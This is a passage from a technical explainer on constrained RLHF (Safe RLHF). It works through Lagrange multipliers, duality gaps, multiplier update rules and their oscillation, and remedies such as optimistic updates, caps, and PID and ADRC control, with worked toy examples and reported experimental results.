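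When the budget is exactly −1, only the policy that always gives the safe response meets it. No policy is strictly below the budget, so Slater's condition fails. D approaches the correct value, −0.35, only as λ goes to infinity. At every finite λ, the harmful response keeps some probability, because the reference policy gave it some and the exponential is never zero.

### What happens when the reward rises

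Suppose the harmful response becomes twice as rewarding, perhaps because developers switched to a reward model with more widely spread scores. The odds of the harmful response become exp(4 − 4λ). Under the budget, λ* rises to about 1.35, which keeps the harmful share at 20%. If the weight stayed fixed at 0.85 instead, the share would rise to about 65%.

A fixed weight can also be too strict. If the harmful response's reward falls from 1 to 0.5, a weight of 0.85 reduces its share to 8%, well below what the budget allows. With a fixed budget instead, λ* would fall to 0.60 and the share would again be 20%. λ* changes by half as much as the reward gap, which exactly cancels the effect on the odds because the two costs differ by 2.

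Raising the harmful response's reward can't make the policy give it more often, because λ rises to match. In this sense, constrained training doesn't trade safety away. Within the limit, though, the policy still trades reward against harm. It gives the harmful response as often as the limit allows, because only that response earns a reward. Developers who find 20% unacceptable need to set a lower limit.

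### The parametrisation gap

So far the policy could be any distribution over responses. In practice, it is a neural network whose output probabilities depend on its weights in a non-convex way, so the argument for strong duality doesn't apply directly to the weights.

Paternain and colleagues dealt with a related difficulty in general reinforcement learning. When an agent acts over many steps, its choices affect which states it visits later, so total reward isn't a concave function of the policy even if the policy is unrestricted. They proved that the duality gap is still zero if rewards are bounded and Slater's condition holds.

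The proof represents a policy by how often it takes each action in each state. Total reward and total cost are linear in these frequencies. Averaging the frequencies of two policies, with any weights, gives the frequencies of a third policy, whose reward and cost are the same weighted averages of theirs. The best achievable reward is therefore a concave function of the cost budget, which together with Slater's condition makes the duality gap zero. Single-response RLHF doesn't need this change of representation, because the response probabilities are already the frequencies.

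For restricted policies, Paternain and colleagues suppose that the network can match any policy to within a total difference of ε in its action probabilities, in every state. The optimal value of the dual problem then falls short of the unrestricted optimum by at most

(B₀ + ‖λ‖ · B) · ε / (1 − γ).

B₀ bounds the main reward, and B bounds the rewards used for constraints. ‖λ‖ is the sum of the optimal multipliers for a slightly stricter version of the problem, and γ sets how much future rewards count. For a single response, the last factor is 1. The loss shrinks in proportion to ε, but it also depends on ‖λ‖, so the same network error can cause a much larger loss when the limit is tight.

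In one experiment, a simulated agent had to reach a goal across one of two bridges and avoid the shorter, unsafe one with 99% probability. Solving the inner maximisation exactly made the duality gap all but vanish. With one approximate policy update per step, the gap shrank more slowly. Forcing the agent to treat groups of neighbouring squares alike made the gap larger, and with the coarsest grouping the agent failed to learn a successful policy.

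The gap appears in the two-response example if the network can produce only p = 10% or p = 50%. The first policy has the Lagrangian −0.084 + 0.2λ and the second 0.5 − 0.6λ. The dual function reaches its minimum of 0.062 where these lines cross, at λ = 0.73. The only policy within budget is worth −0.084, which leaves a gap of 0.146. The Lagrangian favors the 50% policy, which is over budget, when λ is below 0.73, and the 10% policy, which is safer than necessary, when λ is above it. No value of λ produces p = 20%, which would exactly meet the budget, and a multiplier that fluctuates around 0.73 would make the policy alternate between 10% and 50%.

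Using the 50% policy for a random quarter of requests and the 10% policy for the rest would give an average of exactly 20%. This kind of mixing is always possible with unrestricted policies, but may not be with a network that has one set of weights.

*Position* (2025), a paper arguing for constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning, proves a similar result for a simple one-dimensional problem. Every penalty coefficient gives a solution that either breaks the constraint or satisfies it by more than necessary, which worsens the objective. The same can happen in other problems where the set of achievable trade-offs is non-convex around the chosen limit.

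Language models are far more flexible than my crude network, so their duality gap may well be small. *ConstrainedSQL* (2025), which trains language models to write database queries under constraints, proves that the gap depends mainly on how well the network can represent unrestricted policies, and vanishes if it can represent them perfectly. Paternain and colleagues are more cautious about the networks common in their field, because many output only the mean and perhaps the variance of a distribution. That objection doesn't apply to a language model, which outputs a probability for every possible next token.

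But ε is hard to measure for a large model. Paternain and colleagues' bound is also on the value of the dual problem, not on the average cost of the policy that training returns, so a small duality gap doesn't by itself guarantee that the finished model is within budget.

### The scalarization fallacy

In standard constrained reinforcement learning, finding λ* once, fixing it, and training on r − λ*c as an ordinary reward often produces the wrong policy, even though strong duality seems to justify this shortcut. *ReLOAD* (Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2023) calls this the scalarization fallacy.

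Removing the KL penalty from the two-response example shows why. The harmful response now scores 1 − λ and the safe one scores λ. If λ is below 0.5, the best policy always gives the harmful response, and if λ is above 0.5, it never does. The correct multiplier λ* is exactly 0.5, where the responses tie, so every p from 0 to 100% scores the same. Maximizing the score at λ* can therefore return any of these policies, not just the one with p = 20%.

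*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives another example in which the best policy within a cost budget has to be random. An agent starts in one of two states, left or right. Moving from left to right earns a reward but incurs a cost, staying on the left does neither, and starting on the right earns a reward and a credit against the cost. If the agent starts on the left three quarters of the time and only the next step counts, the best policy within a budget of zero moves right from the left state with probability 1/3. No policy that always makes the same choice does as well within the budget. Without a constraint, some optimal policy always makes the same choice in a given state, and standard methods tend to return such a policy. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) shows that the problem remains when later steps also count. With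 future rewards discounted by a factor of 1/4 per step and a suitable starting distribution, the only optimal policy chooses between two actions with equal probability.

The blog post compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who chooses at random, every strategy wins equally often on average, so always playing rock does as well as anything else. But an opponent who can respond will beat it by playing paper. Similarly, a constrained policy has to do well against λ*, and λ* has to be a best response to that policy.

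Even without a KL penalty, a fixed weight still works when the limit is extreme, as *ReLOAD* points out. If the budget in the example were −1, the right policy would always give the safe response, and any λ above 0.5 would produce that policy.

In RLHF the KL penalty removes the ties. For any β above zero, each λ has a single optimal policy, π_λ, so training at λ* can only return π_λ*. *Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) relies on this uniqueness to choose responses at inference time, and Huang and colleagues rely on it to compute λ* before training the policy. A single fixed λ is therefore enough if the KL penalty is active, the network can represent the optimal policy, and λ is correct for the reward model, cost model, prompts, budget and β being used. Paternain and colleagues note that when the duality gap is zero, varying the budget gives the same set of optimal trade-offs as varying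 the weight.

How close a fixed λ has to be to λ* depends on β. In the example with β = 0.5, setting λ 0.05 too low raises the harmful share from 20% to 23%, and setting it 0.05 too high lowers the share to 17%. With β = 0.05, λ* is about 0.53, and the same errors give harmful shares of 65% and 3%. At a KL weight as small as the 0.001 in Anthropic's early runs, the optimal policy is still unique in theory, but a fixed λ would have to be almost exactly right to keep the policy near its budget.

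## Training the policy and the multiplier together

Developers seldom know the correct multiplier λ before training, so *Safe RLHF* searches for it during training by alternating small updates to the policy and to λ. The policy never fully adapts to one value of λ before λ changes again, so the exact solutions above describe where training should end rather than its intermediate steps.

### One training step

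A step has five parts:

1. The current policy writes two responses to each prompt in a batch.
2. The reward model and the cost model score each finished response, and the frozen reference policy supplies the probabilities for the KL penalty.
3. Two value functions, one for reward and one for cost, help estimate how much each token (a word or part of a word) improved or worsened the outcome.
4. PPO uses both estimates to update the policy.
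5. The multiplier rises if a moving average of recent costs is above the budget, and falls if it is below.

Training therefore runs six networks at once, against four for ordinary PPO.

The two scores arrive only with the last token of a response, but the KL penalty applies to every token. Let k_t be log(π/π_ref) for token t. The reward and cost of that token are

r̂_t = r_t − βk_t and ĉ_t = c_t + βk_t,

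where r_t and c_t are zero until the last token, when they equal the two models' scores. Moving away from the reference policy lowers the reward and also raises the cost.

The estimates in the third part are called advantages. An advantage is the gap between how a response turned out after a given token and what the value function had predicted. Clipping aside, the policy update follows the combined advantage

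A = (A_r − λA_c) / (1 + λ).

Suppose a token has a reward advantage of 1.5 and a cost advantage of 2. Raising λ from 0.5 to 1 lowers the combined advantage from 0.33 to −0.25, so the update makes the token less likely instead of more likely.

PPO's clipping limits how far one batch can move the policy. With the clip range of 0.1 in *Safe RLHF*, the loss should stop improving once a token's probability has moved more than 10% in the favourable direction. The published equations clip the reward and cost parts separately, and they clip the cost part on the wrong side. For a token with a cost advantage of 1, the loss keeps improving even as the token's probability falls below half its old value, whereas correct clipping would stop the improvement at 90% of the old value. This matters little while each batch changes the policy only slightly, but anyone implementing the equations should combine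 the advantages first and clip once. The sample code in *Lagrangian Methods*, from the documentation of the safe reinforcement learning library SafePO, does this and also divides the combined advantage by 1 + λ.

The policy update in *Safe RLHF* also includes an ordinary imitation loss on example answers. Its usual purpose is to stop reinforcement learning from eroding general ability. Dai and colleagues used the Alpaca instruction data for this loss because the base model's pretraining text wasn't available.

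Implementations differ in whether they update the policy or the multiplier first. *Lagrangian Methods*, from another safe reinforcement learning library, OmniSafe, also updates the multiplier after the policy. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which uses the Safe RLHF objective and its released scoring models as a test bed, updates the multiplier first, then takes one PPO step on the single reward r − λc.

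### Why the loss includes a division by 1 + λ

Both r̂ and ĉ contain the full KL charge. Dropping the token subscripts, the combination is

r̂ − λĉ = (r − βk) − λ(c + βk) = r − λc − (1 + λ)βk.

Dividing by 1 + λ gives

(r̂ − λĉ) / (1 + λ) = (r − λc) / (1 + λ) − βk.

The KL weight is β for every λ. If only the reward included the KL penalty, dividing by 1 + λ would reduce the weight to β/(1 + λ), which is a tenth of β at λ = 9.

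The division also makes the weights on reward and cost add up to one. At λ = 1 each counts for half, and at λ = 4 cost counts for 80%. Without the division, a jump in λ would enlarge the whole reinforcement learning gradient and overwhelm the imitation loss, which is not divided.

As a side effect, training uses a larger KL weight than the Lagrangian from the previous section. Multiplying the last expression by 1 + λ doesn't change which policy is best, and it shows that training maximises r − λc with a KL weight of (1 + λ)β instead of β. A policy that settles exactly on the budget still satisfies the constraint, but training keeps it closer to the reference policy than a KL weight of β would.

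In the two-response example, the odds of the harmful response become exp((1 − 2λ) / (0.5(1 + λ))). Meeting the budget of −0.6 now takes a multiplier of about 1.30 instead of 0.85. As λ grows, the odds approach exp(−4), so the harmful share has a floor of 1.8%. No λ could meet a budget that allows only 1%, whereas the ordinary Lagrangian would meet it at λ = 1.65. With the β of 0.1 in *Safe RLHF* and costs that spread over many points, the floor is too low to matter much. It could matter in a run with a heavy KL penalty or a cost between 0 and 1.

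### How fast the multiplier moves

Let C̄ be the moving average of the cost model's scores and α the multiplier's learning rate. In the sign convention used here, the update in *Safe RLHF* is

ln λ_new = ln λ + α · λ · (C̄ − d).

Updating ln λ keeps λ positive, since an exponential is always positive. The more common rule adds α(C̄ − d) to λ itself and resets any negative result to zero. The logarithmic update has an extra factor of λ because, by the chain rule, the derivative of λ(C̄ − d) with respect to ln λ is λ(C̄ − d).

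The factor of λ in the update makes its speed depend on the current value of λ. With α = 0.04 and an average cost 2 points over budget, starting from λ = 1 raises the logarithm by 0.04 × 1 × 2 = 0.08, so λ becomes 1 × e^0.08 ≈ 1.083. Starting from λ = 0.5 raises the logarithm by only 0.04, so λ becomes about 0.520, which is about a quarter of the increase from λ = 1.

Each update therefore lowers 1/λ by about α times the excess, or 0.08 here. At this excess, raising λ from 0.5 to 1 takes 13 updates, and raising it from 0.1 to 1 takes about 114. The additive rule with the same α would need 12 updates to raise λ from 0.1 to 1.

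λ therefore recovers slowly after the policy has been under budget for a long time. If the policy stays 2 points under budget for 100 updates, λ falls from 1 to about 0.11. If the policy then drifts 2 points over, λ needs about as many updates to return to 1, and in the meantime training gives harm too little weight. Dai and colleagues write that the alternating updates let the multiplier reflect changes in harm rapidly. This claim is reasonable when λ is near 1, but not when λ has become small.

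When λ is large, the rule can increase it very quickly. If the excess stayed at 2, λ would rise from 1 to 2.1 after seven updates, 4.0 after ten and more than 60 after fourteen. Normally the policy becomes safer before that happens. Dividing by 1 + λ also limits the effect, since increasing λ from 4 to 60 only raises the weight on cost from 80% to 98%.

The multiplier's starting value matters more than usual under this rule. SafePO's sample settings start the multiplier at 0.001 and update it with the Adam optimiser, which adapts its step size. Under the Safe RLHF rule, with the same α and excess as above, a multiplier starting at 0.001 would need about 12,500 updates to reach 1.

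C̄ is a moving average over several batches because the average of a single batch is noisy. In a batch of 100 responses whose costs have a standard deviation of 5, the batch average has a standard error of 0.5, which is large when the policy's average cost is close to the budget. The moving average reduces this noise but makes C̄ slower to reflect real changes. It uses the cost model's raw scores, so the KL term in ĉ affects the policy but doesn't count towards the budget.

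### The settings of the three rounds

Dai and colleagues ran the procedure three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, and called the results Beaver-v1, v2 and v3.

| Setting | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Budget on average cost | 0 | −3 | −3 |
| Starting λ | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Multiplier learning rate α | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| Weight of the imitation loss | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| Passes over the prompts | 3 | 3 | 4 |
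| Prompts in total | 5,318 | 4,893 | 5,550 |
| Prompts from red-teaming | 0 | 464 | 636 |

In the paper's own sign convention, these budgets are d = 0 and d = 3. Throughout, the KL weight was 0.1 and the policy's initial learning rate was about 0.00001.

Besides changing the budget, the second and third rounds let the multiplier move four times as fast and gave the imitation loss much less weight. Each round also used the previous round's finished model as its reference policy. The KL penalty therefore limited how far the policy moved within a round, but not its total drift from Alpaca-7B over the three rounds.

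### What the three rounds achieved

Human annotators labelled 53.08% of Alpaca-7B's responses to the evaluation prompts as harmful, and 2.45% of Beaver-v3's. Humans and GPT-4 also compared the models' responses in pairs, and the researchers converted these preferences into Elo scores. From Alpaca-7B to Beaver-v3, helpfulness rose by 364 points in the human comparisons and 245 in GPT-4's, while harmlessness rose by 238 and 268 points, respectively. On the usual Elo scale, gains of that size mean judges would prefer Beaver-v3 to Alpaca-7B about 80–89% of the time.

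These were strong results for 2023, and the two kinds of judge largely agreed. They are evidence that the whole pipeline works, but much weaker evidence for the min-max updates, since the data, scoring models and prompts also changed from round to round. Dai and colleagues credit the multiplier for keeping harmlessness steady while reward rose in the third round. But the data and several settings had also changed by then, and the paper plots the multiplier only for the first round.

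The test prompts also favour the later models somewhat. The researchers wrote some of them for the 14 harm categories, took others from public datasets and held out a tenth of the prompts from each red-teaming phase. Red-teamers had kept the red-teaming prompts because they exposed weaknesses in Beaver-v1 or Beaver-v2, so the early models were bound to do badly on them, while Beaver-v3 had trained on similar attacks.

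The project spent about $70,000 on annotation and $120,000 on training equipment. Each round took roughly two weeks of annotation and one of quality control, followed by 10 to 20 hours of training on a server with eight GPUs. An adaptive multiplier avoids the need to search over fixed weights. At this scale, though, trying seven fixed weights would take 70 to 140 hours, which is short compared with the three weeks needed to prepare each round's data.

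### The comparison with seven fixed weights

To test the multiplier, Dai and colleagues trained policies on r − νc with the weight ν fixed at 0.01, 0.5, 1, 2, 5, 10 or 100. They measured how often each policy's responses beat Alpaca-7B's for helpfulness and for harmlessness. According to the *Safe RLHF* preprint, GPT-4 judged the comparisons. Weights of 0.01 and 0.5 favoured helpfulness at the expense of harmlessness, and weights of 5, 10 and 100 did the reverse. Weights of 1 and 2 gave a better balance, but the researchers rated their improvements below Safe RLHF's.

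The result is a little puzzling, since in theory the right fixed weight should lead to the same policy. One possible reason is that none of the seven fixed weights was the right one. The plot's curve extends the fixed-weight results to other values, but nobody trained a policy at 1.5 or 3. Another possible reason is that real training stops long before the optimum, so the resulting policy depends on how the weight changes during training. A run whose multiplier starts at 1, rises while the model is harmful and then falls may get closer to the optimum in 300 steps than a run that uses the final value throughout.

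The KL penalty may also have differed between the fixed-weight runs and Safe RLHF. The paper's formula for the fixed-weight reward does not divide by 1 + ν. If the runs used that formula as written and kept β at 0.1, the policy trained with ν = 2 had a KL weight of 0.1, while Safe RLHF at λ = 2 has an effective weight of 0.3. With ν and λ at 100, the weights are 0.1 and 10.1. Some of the over-optimisation at high fixed weights could then come from a KL penalty too weak for the size of the reward, and a developer could fix that without an adaptive multiplier.

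Dai and colleagues picked checkpoints the same way for every method, which makes the comparison fairer, but they report no variation across random seeds and used only one 7B model and one multiplier schedule. The experiment supports the modest claim that an adaptive multiplier beat a coarse grid of fixed weights in one setting. A sharper test would be to train again with λ fixed at the value where it settles and the KL weight matched, and to repeat both runs with several seeds.

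*Certifiable Safe RLHF* makes a related comparison between a varying and a fixed weight on its own penalty for harmful responses. A weight that varied between 3 and 10 made safe nearly half of the unsafe responses to jailbreak prompts (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards). A fixed weight of 30 brought every response under the safety threshold but cut helpfulness sharply, even for responses that were already safe. Because 30 is three times the top of the variable range, the experiment mainly shows the effect of making the weight larger, not of fixing it.

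### Later reruns

Other groups have since used Safe RLHF as a baseline, which gives some independent evidence. Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) report the largest set of figures in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They evaluated the released Alpaca-based model and trained a new one from Llama3.2-3B.

| Model | Average cost | Safe by cost model | Safe by GPT-4 | Change in reward |
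|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% | |
| Alpaca-7B after Safe RLHF | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% | −0.71 |
| Llama3.2-3B | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% | |
| Llama3.2-3B after Safe RLHF | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% | −1.20 |

Safety improved greatly in both cases, but the harm rate stayed far above 2.45%. The two safety columns aren't directly comparable, because GPT-4 judged a mostly separate set of prompts. The cost model also overstates the Llama run's safety, because it supplied the training signal for that run. Unlike in the original study, helpfulness fell, at least as measured by the reward model.

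Another rerun, on Llama3.2-3B, points to the opposite conclusion about helpfulness. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* used GPT-4 to compare the Safe RLHF model with its starting model on 100 unseen prompts. GPT-4 preferred the trained model 76% of the time for helpfulness and 77% for harmlessness. The rerun isn't an exact replication because its cost model was trained on comparisons alone, and a judge's preference is a different measure from a reward score. The researchers also trained the baseline once at each of five budgets. The baseline met budgets of 0, −4 and −7 but missed −9 and −12. With one run per budget, it is hard to tell whether the strictest budgets were unattainable or the multiplier hadn't risen far enough.

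*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) adds a comparison of Safe RLHF with PPO trained on reward alone, using the smaller Llama-3.2-1B and Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge. Safe RLHF won 79.4% of comparisons for helpfulness and 76.5% for harmlessness, compared with 72.5% and 60.7% for PPO. The average cost was −2.97 for Safe RLHF and −0.57 for PPO.

Safe RLHF also reached a higher average reward than PPO in that experiment, 4.05 against 2.78, which is suspicious because a constraint can't raise the best achievable value of reward minus KL penalty. Either the constrained policy must have moved further from its reference, or the PPO baseline wasn't fully trained. If the baseline was undertrained, part of the helpfulness gap would be due to that rather than to the constraint.

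The reruns make it fairly safe to conclude that Safe RLHF reduces measured harm in models from 1B to 7B parameters. None of them tested a fixed weight, so the evidence that adapting λ works better than choosing a good fixed value still comes mostly from the original seven runs.

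## Why the multiplier oscillates and how to damp it

The policy and the multiplier can circle the saddle point, where training should in theory end, without settling on it. This happens because each update to one depends on an earlier value of the other.

### The lag

The ordinary update raises λ in proportion to how far the average cost exceeds the budget, so λ is a running total of past excesses. It keeps growing while the policy is over budget, even if the excess is shrinking fast. λ therefore peaks just as the average cost reaches the budget, and its high value keeps pushing the cost down. λ then falls while the policy is under budget, and is lowest when the cost rises back through the budget.

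Control engineers call this kind of rule integral control. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) trained simulated robots with the usual multiplier update and found that λ and the cost oscillated a quarter of a cycle apart, which is typical of a badly tuned integral controller.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* contains a toy problem with one prompt and two responses. In the cost convention used here, the harmful response has reward 1 and cost 1, and the safe one has reward 0 and cost 0. The budget is 0.3, so the policy may give the harmful response at most 30% of the time. The reference policy gives it exactly that often, and β is 0.05. The best policy is therefore the reference policy, and λ* is 1, the value at which the penalty cancels the harmful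 response's extra reward. The policy and the multiplier both use a step size of 0.6.

Suppose training starts at the reference policy with λ = 0, and each step updates the policy, then updates λ using the new policy's cost. The policy starts at the right answer, but the first update moves it away because λ = 0 does not penalize harm. The figures below are calculated from these updates, not taken from the paper.

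| Step | Harmful share | λ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 0.00 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.99 |
| 10 | 38% | 1.86 |
| 11 | 27% | 1.84 |
| 18 | 5% | 0.96 |

λ gets to its correct value around step 5, when the harmful share is at its worst. By the time the share is back at 30%, λ is nearly twice what it should be, and the policy goes on to become much safer than the budget requires.

### Rotation around the saddle point

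A bilinear game shows the same circling with everything else removed. One player chooses x to maximise σxy and the other chooses y to minimise it, so the saddle point is at x = y = 0. If both players update at the same time with step size α, then

x_new = x + ασy and y_new = y − ασx.

When we square and add these, the cross terms cancel, which leaves

x_new² + y_new² = (1 + α²σ²)(x² + y²).

Each update moves at a right angle to the line to the saddle point, so it lands slightly further out, multiplying the distance by √(1 + α²σ²). With α = 0.1 and σ = 1, the distance grows by 0.5% per step and about 145-fold over 1,000 steps. Smaller steps slow this growth but don't reverse it.

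In constrained RLHF, the KL penalty damps the oscillation by pulling the policy back toward the reference policy. The multiplier λ has no such damping because the Lagrangian is linear in λ. Training settles only when the pull on the policy is stronger than the outward drift.

### Why a good average doesn't help

Many convergence proofs avoid the problem by averaging the players' positions over training. In the bilinear game with σ = 1 and a step size of 0.01, players that start at distance 1 from the saddle point are at distance 1.65 after 10,000 steps. But their average position is within 0.03 of the saddle point, because positions on opposite sides of the circle cancel.

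To deploy the average policy of a language model, developers would have to save every checkpoint and pick one at random for each request. If half the checkpoints gave harmful responses 5% of the time and the other half 55%, this mixture would meet a 30% budget, but no individual checkpoint would be close to it. Averaging the checkpoints' weights into one network generally wouldn't produce the same policy, because response probabilities aren't linear in the weights. Developers normally deploy the last iterate, so whether the deployed model meets the budget depends on where that iterate falls on the circle.

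### When the toy problem settles

In the paper's run, the plain updates failed to converge on the toy problem. A linear approximation near the saddle point explains why and shows that the failure was avoidable. This calculation isn't in the paper.

Let v be the error in the policy's log-odds of giving the harmful response, m the error in λ, and s the step size for both. Near the saddle point, the harmful share changes by 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 per unit of v. If both sides update simultaneously, then

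v_new = v − s(0.05v + m) and m_new = m + 0.21sv.

Under these updates, the pair (v, m) moves in a spiral. The determinant of the update, 1 − 0.05s + 0.21s², is the factor by which the square of the spiral's size changes at each step. At s = 0.6 the factor is 1.046, so the spiral grows by 2.3% per step and doubles about every 31 steps. When s is below about 0.24, the factor is less than 1 and the spiral shrinks.

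If the λ update uses the cost of the already updated policy, the 0.21s² term disappears and the factor becomes 1 − 0.05s. At s = 0.6 the factor is 0.97, and the spiral shrinks by 1.5% per step with the same step size that made it grow before. Divergence in this problem therefore depends on both the step size and the order of the updates. The approximation only holds near the saddle point, so it doesn't guarantee convergence from a distant start.

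The paper's general algorithm alternates updates, using the new policy to update λ, but its explanation of why plain methods fail uses simultaneous updates. Ramirez and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Dual Optimistic Ascent (PI Control) is the Augmented Lagrangian Method in Disguise*, note that researchers often prefer alternating updates for constrained problems because they have stronger guarantees and require no more computation.

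The policy and λ updates can be simultaneous in effect even when the code updates λ last. This happens when the policy generates a batch and trains on it, and λ is then updated from the costs of that same batch, because those costs reflect the policy before its update. The *Safe RLHF* step described earlier works this way, and its moving average adds costs from still older policies. Updating λ from the fresh batch first and then training the policy with the new λ makes the updates alternate without extra sampling.

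The 0.05 in these formulas is β, the KL weight, so all the damping comes from the KL penalty. The step-size threshold for simultaneous updates is β/0.21, which would fall from 0.24 to below 0.005 if β were 0.001.

### Optimistic updates

An optimistic update compensates for the lag by extrapolating the latest change one step ahead. It replaces the current gradient g_t with 2g_t − g_{t−1}, which is g_t plus its change since the previous step. Suppose the average cost was 3 points over budget and is now 2 over. The plain rule would raise λ in proportion to 2, while the optimistic rule would raise it in proportion to 1. If the excess later fell from 1.5 to 0.5 in one step, the optimistic rule would use −0.5, and λ would begin to fall while the policy was still slightly over budget.

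In the bilinear game with α = 0.1, optimistic updates for both players shrink the distance to the equilibrium to about 0.6% of its starting value in 1,000 steps, while plain updates increase it 145-fold.

*Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* proves a similar result for constrained RLHF. Its error measure adds the KL divergence between the optimal policy and the current one to the squared error in λ. With optimistic updates on both sides, a bound on this error shrinks by a constant factor at every step, so the last iterate converges to the saddle point. The proof makes three assumptions:

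- Some policy is strictly within budget, which is Slater's condition.
- All reward and cost scores have a finite bound.
- The reference policy gives every possible response at least some minimum probability p_min.

The step sizes must also be suitable, and the policy must be able to represent any distribution over responses. For a neural network, the theorem guarantees only that the last iterate gets within some distance of the saddle point. That distance depends on the errors in the policy updates and on p_min. A response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so p_min is tiny for a language model, and the distance may be too large for the guarantee to be of much use.

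The paper's experiment is therefore more informative for practice. The researchers trained a reproduction of Alpaca-7B on about 27,000 prompts, using the reward and cost models released with Safe RLHF. They chose aggressive settings, with a policy learning rate of 0.00005 and a multiplier step of 0.5. The original Safe RLHF runs used about 0.00001 for the policy and 0.01 to 0.04 for the multiplier. With the aggressive settings, the optimistic method met the safety limit with competitive rewards, while plain updates ended with worse safety. The optimistic policy also scored better on both reward and cost on held-out prompts.

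This is direct evidence from a language model, but it supports only a narrow claim. The plain method used a multiplier step at least twelve times its usual size, so the comparison doesn't show that optimism helps at ordinary settings. The scores came from the same models that guided training. The implementation also differs from the theorem, because the paper describes an optimistic correction only for the multiplier, in ln λ, and ordinary PPO for the policy.

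Extragradient methods take a trial step, compute new gradients there, and then apply those gradients from the original position. This roughly doubles the gradient computation. Optimistic updates avoid this extra work by reusing the previous gradient. *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning* uses an extragradient method to prevent cycling in harder min-max problems. Its language-model test, on the very small Pythia-70m, used a simpler algorithm without the trial step, so it provides no evidence about extragradient training for RLHF.

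### A cap on the multiplier

A simpler remedy is to cap λ. Ji and colleagues did this in *Safe RLHF-V*, their version of Safe RLHF for models that accept images. They found that λ affected stability much more than in text-only training, and that plain multiplier updates could make the model collapse. They therefore reset λ to a maximum value whenever an update would push it higher. They called this cap the "budget bound", although it limits λ rather than cost.

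The training curves have three phases. At first the model's cost is over the safety limit, so λ rises quickly to its cap and stays there while harmful responses become rarer. Then the cost hovers near the limit, and λ, reward and cost all oscillate. In the last phase the curves flatten and λ declines to zero.

Ji and colleagues call this last phase convergence, but a multiplier of zero is a little odd. If the limit still restrained the policy, λ* would be positive. Perhaps reward training no longer pushed the policy toward harm, in which case zero is correct. Or the policy may have become safer than the limit required, and λ was in the falling part of a slow cycle that would have continued in a longer run. Flat curves at the end of a short run are consistent with both explanations.

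Another experiment, using Qwen2-VL-7B, tested how much λ's starting value matters. When λ was fixed at that value, the results were very sensitive to the choice, and the model produced gibberish at extreme values. When λ could adapt, the helpfulness and safety win rates both stayed near 70% whatever the starting value. The cap may be part of the reason, since multipliers that quickly rise to the cap end up at the same value wherever they started. But the experiment didn't compare capped with uncapped multipliers, so the main evidence for the cap is the report that training collapsed without it.

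The finished models did well overall. GPT-4o compared each with its starting model on five benchmarks, where 50% would be a tie.

| Starting model | Average safety win rate | Average helpfulness win rate |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 68% | 75% |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 71% | 73% |
| LLaVA-1.6-7B | 67% | 67% |

Training for safety alone could produce much safer models than Safe RLHF-V. On the team's own benchmark, LLaVA-1.5-7B reached a safety win rate of 95.7% after PPO on safety scores only, compared with 57.9% after Safe RLHF-V. The lower rate isn't a failure, because Safe RLHF-V aims to meet a safety budget rather than maximize safety, but win rates don't measure whether the policy met that budget.

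### PID control

The tests of PID control described here used simulated robots, not language models. Stooke and colleagues extended the integral rule to a PID controller, which is short for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the current excess over the budget and I the running total of past and present excesses, kept at or above zero, then

λ = max(0, K_P · e + K_I · I + K_D · max(0, rise in cost since the last step)).

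The usual multiplier update has only the integral term. The proportional term responds immediately to the current excess and falls to zero when the excess does, so it adds no penalty once the policy meets the budget. The derivative term raises λ when cost is rising, even if the policy is still within budget, but doesn't respond to falling cost, so it doesn't hold back improvement. The integral term is still needed because without it λ would be zero whenever the policy was exactly on budget.

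The researchers compare the process to an oscillator with friction, which the proportional term increases. In the toy problem with alternating updates, this term changes β in the damping formula to β + 0.21K_P. At K_P = 1, that raises the damping from 0.05 to 0.26, and the spiral shrinks by 8.1% per step instead of 1.5%. A larger KL weight would have a similar effect, but it would generally hold the final policy closer to the reference. The proportional term is zero when the cost equals the budget, so it doesn't move the saddle point.

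Stooke and colleagues tested the method in Safety Gym, a set of tasks in which simulated robots move toward goals past hazards. Plain updates overshot or oscillated in most environments. Proportional control removed most of the oscillation over a wide range of multiplier learning rates while returns stayed high. The derivative term removed the remaining overshoot in one of the harder tasks.

Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) object in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that PID control adds settings to tune, lacks theoretical guarantees and often does no better than the plain update.

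### ADRC

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, also consider PID control too sensitive to its settings. They replace it with active disturbance rejection control (ADRC), which makes two changes. The first is a temporary cost limit that starts at the policy's current cost and tightens smoothly to d, so λ never responds to a large initial excess. If the cost starts at 6 and isn't changing, d is −3 and the tightening rate is 0.1 per update, the temporary limit is about 3.6 after 10 updates and −2.6 after 50.

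The second change adds an observer, which keeps a running estimate of everything other than λ that moves the cost, such as noise and the policy's pursuit of reward. The controller subtracts this estimate instead of correcting for the disturbance only after it builds up in the running total. PID control is a special case of the resulting rule.

The researchers ran four reinforcement learning algorithms on two simulated driving tasks. The table gives the share of training during which the policy was over budget.

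| Algorithm | CarPush: plain / PID / ADRC | RacecarGoal: plain / PID / ADRC |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68% / 62% / 42% | 81% / 72% / 47% |
| TRPO | 55% / 45% / 29% | 64% / 49% / 34% |
| DDPG | 66% / 52% / 47% | 71% / 72% / 68% |
| TD3 | 81% / 70% / 41% | 75% / 73% / 71% |

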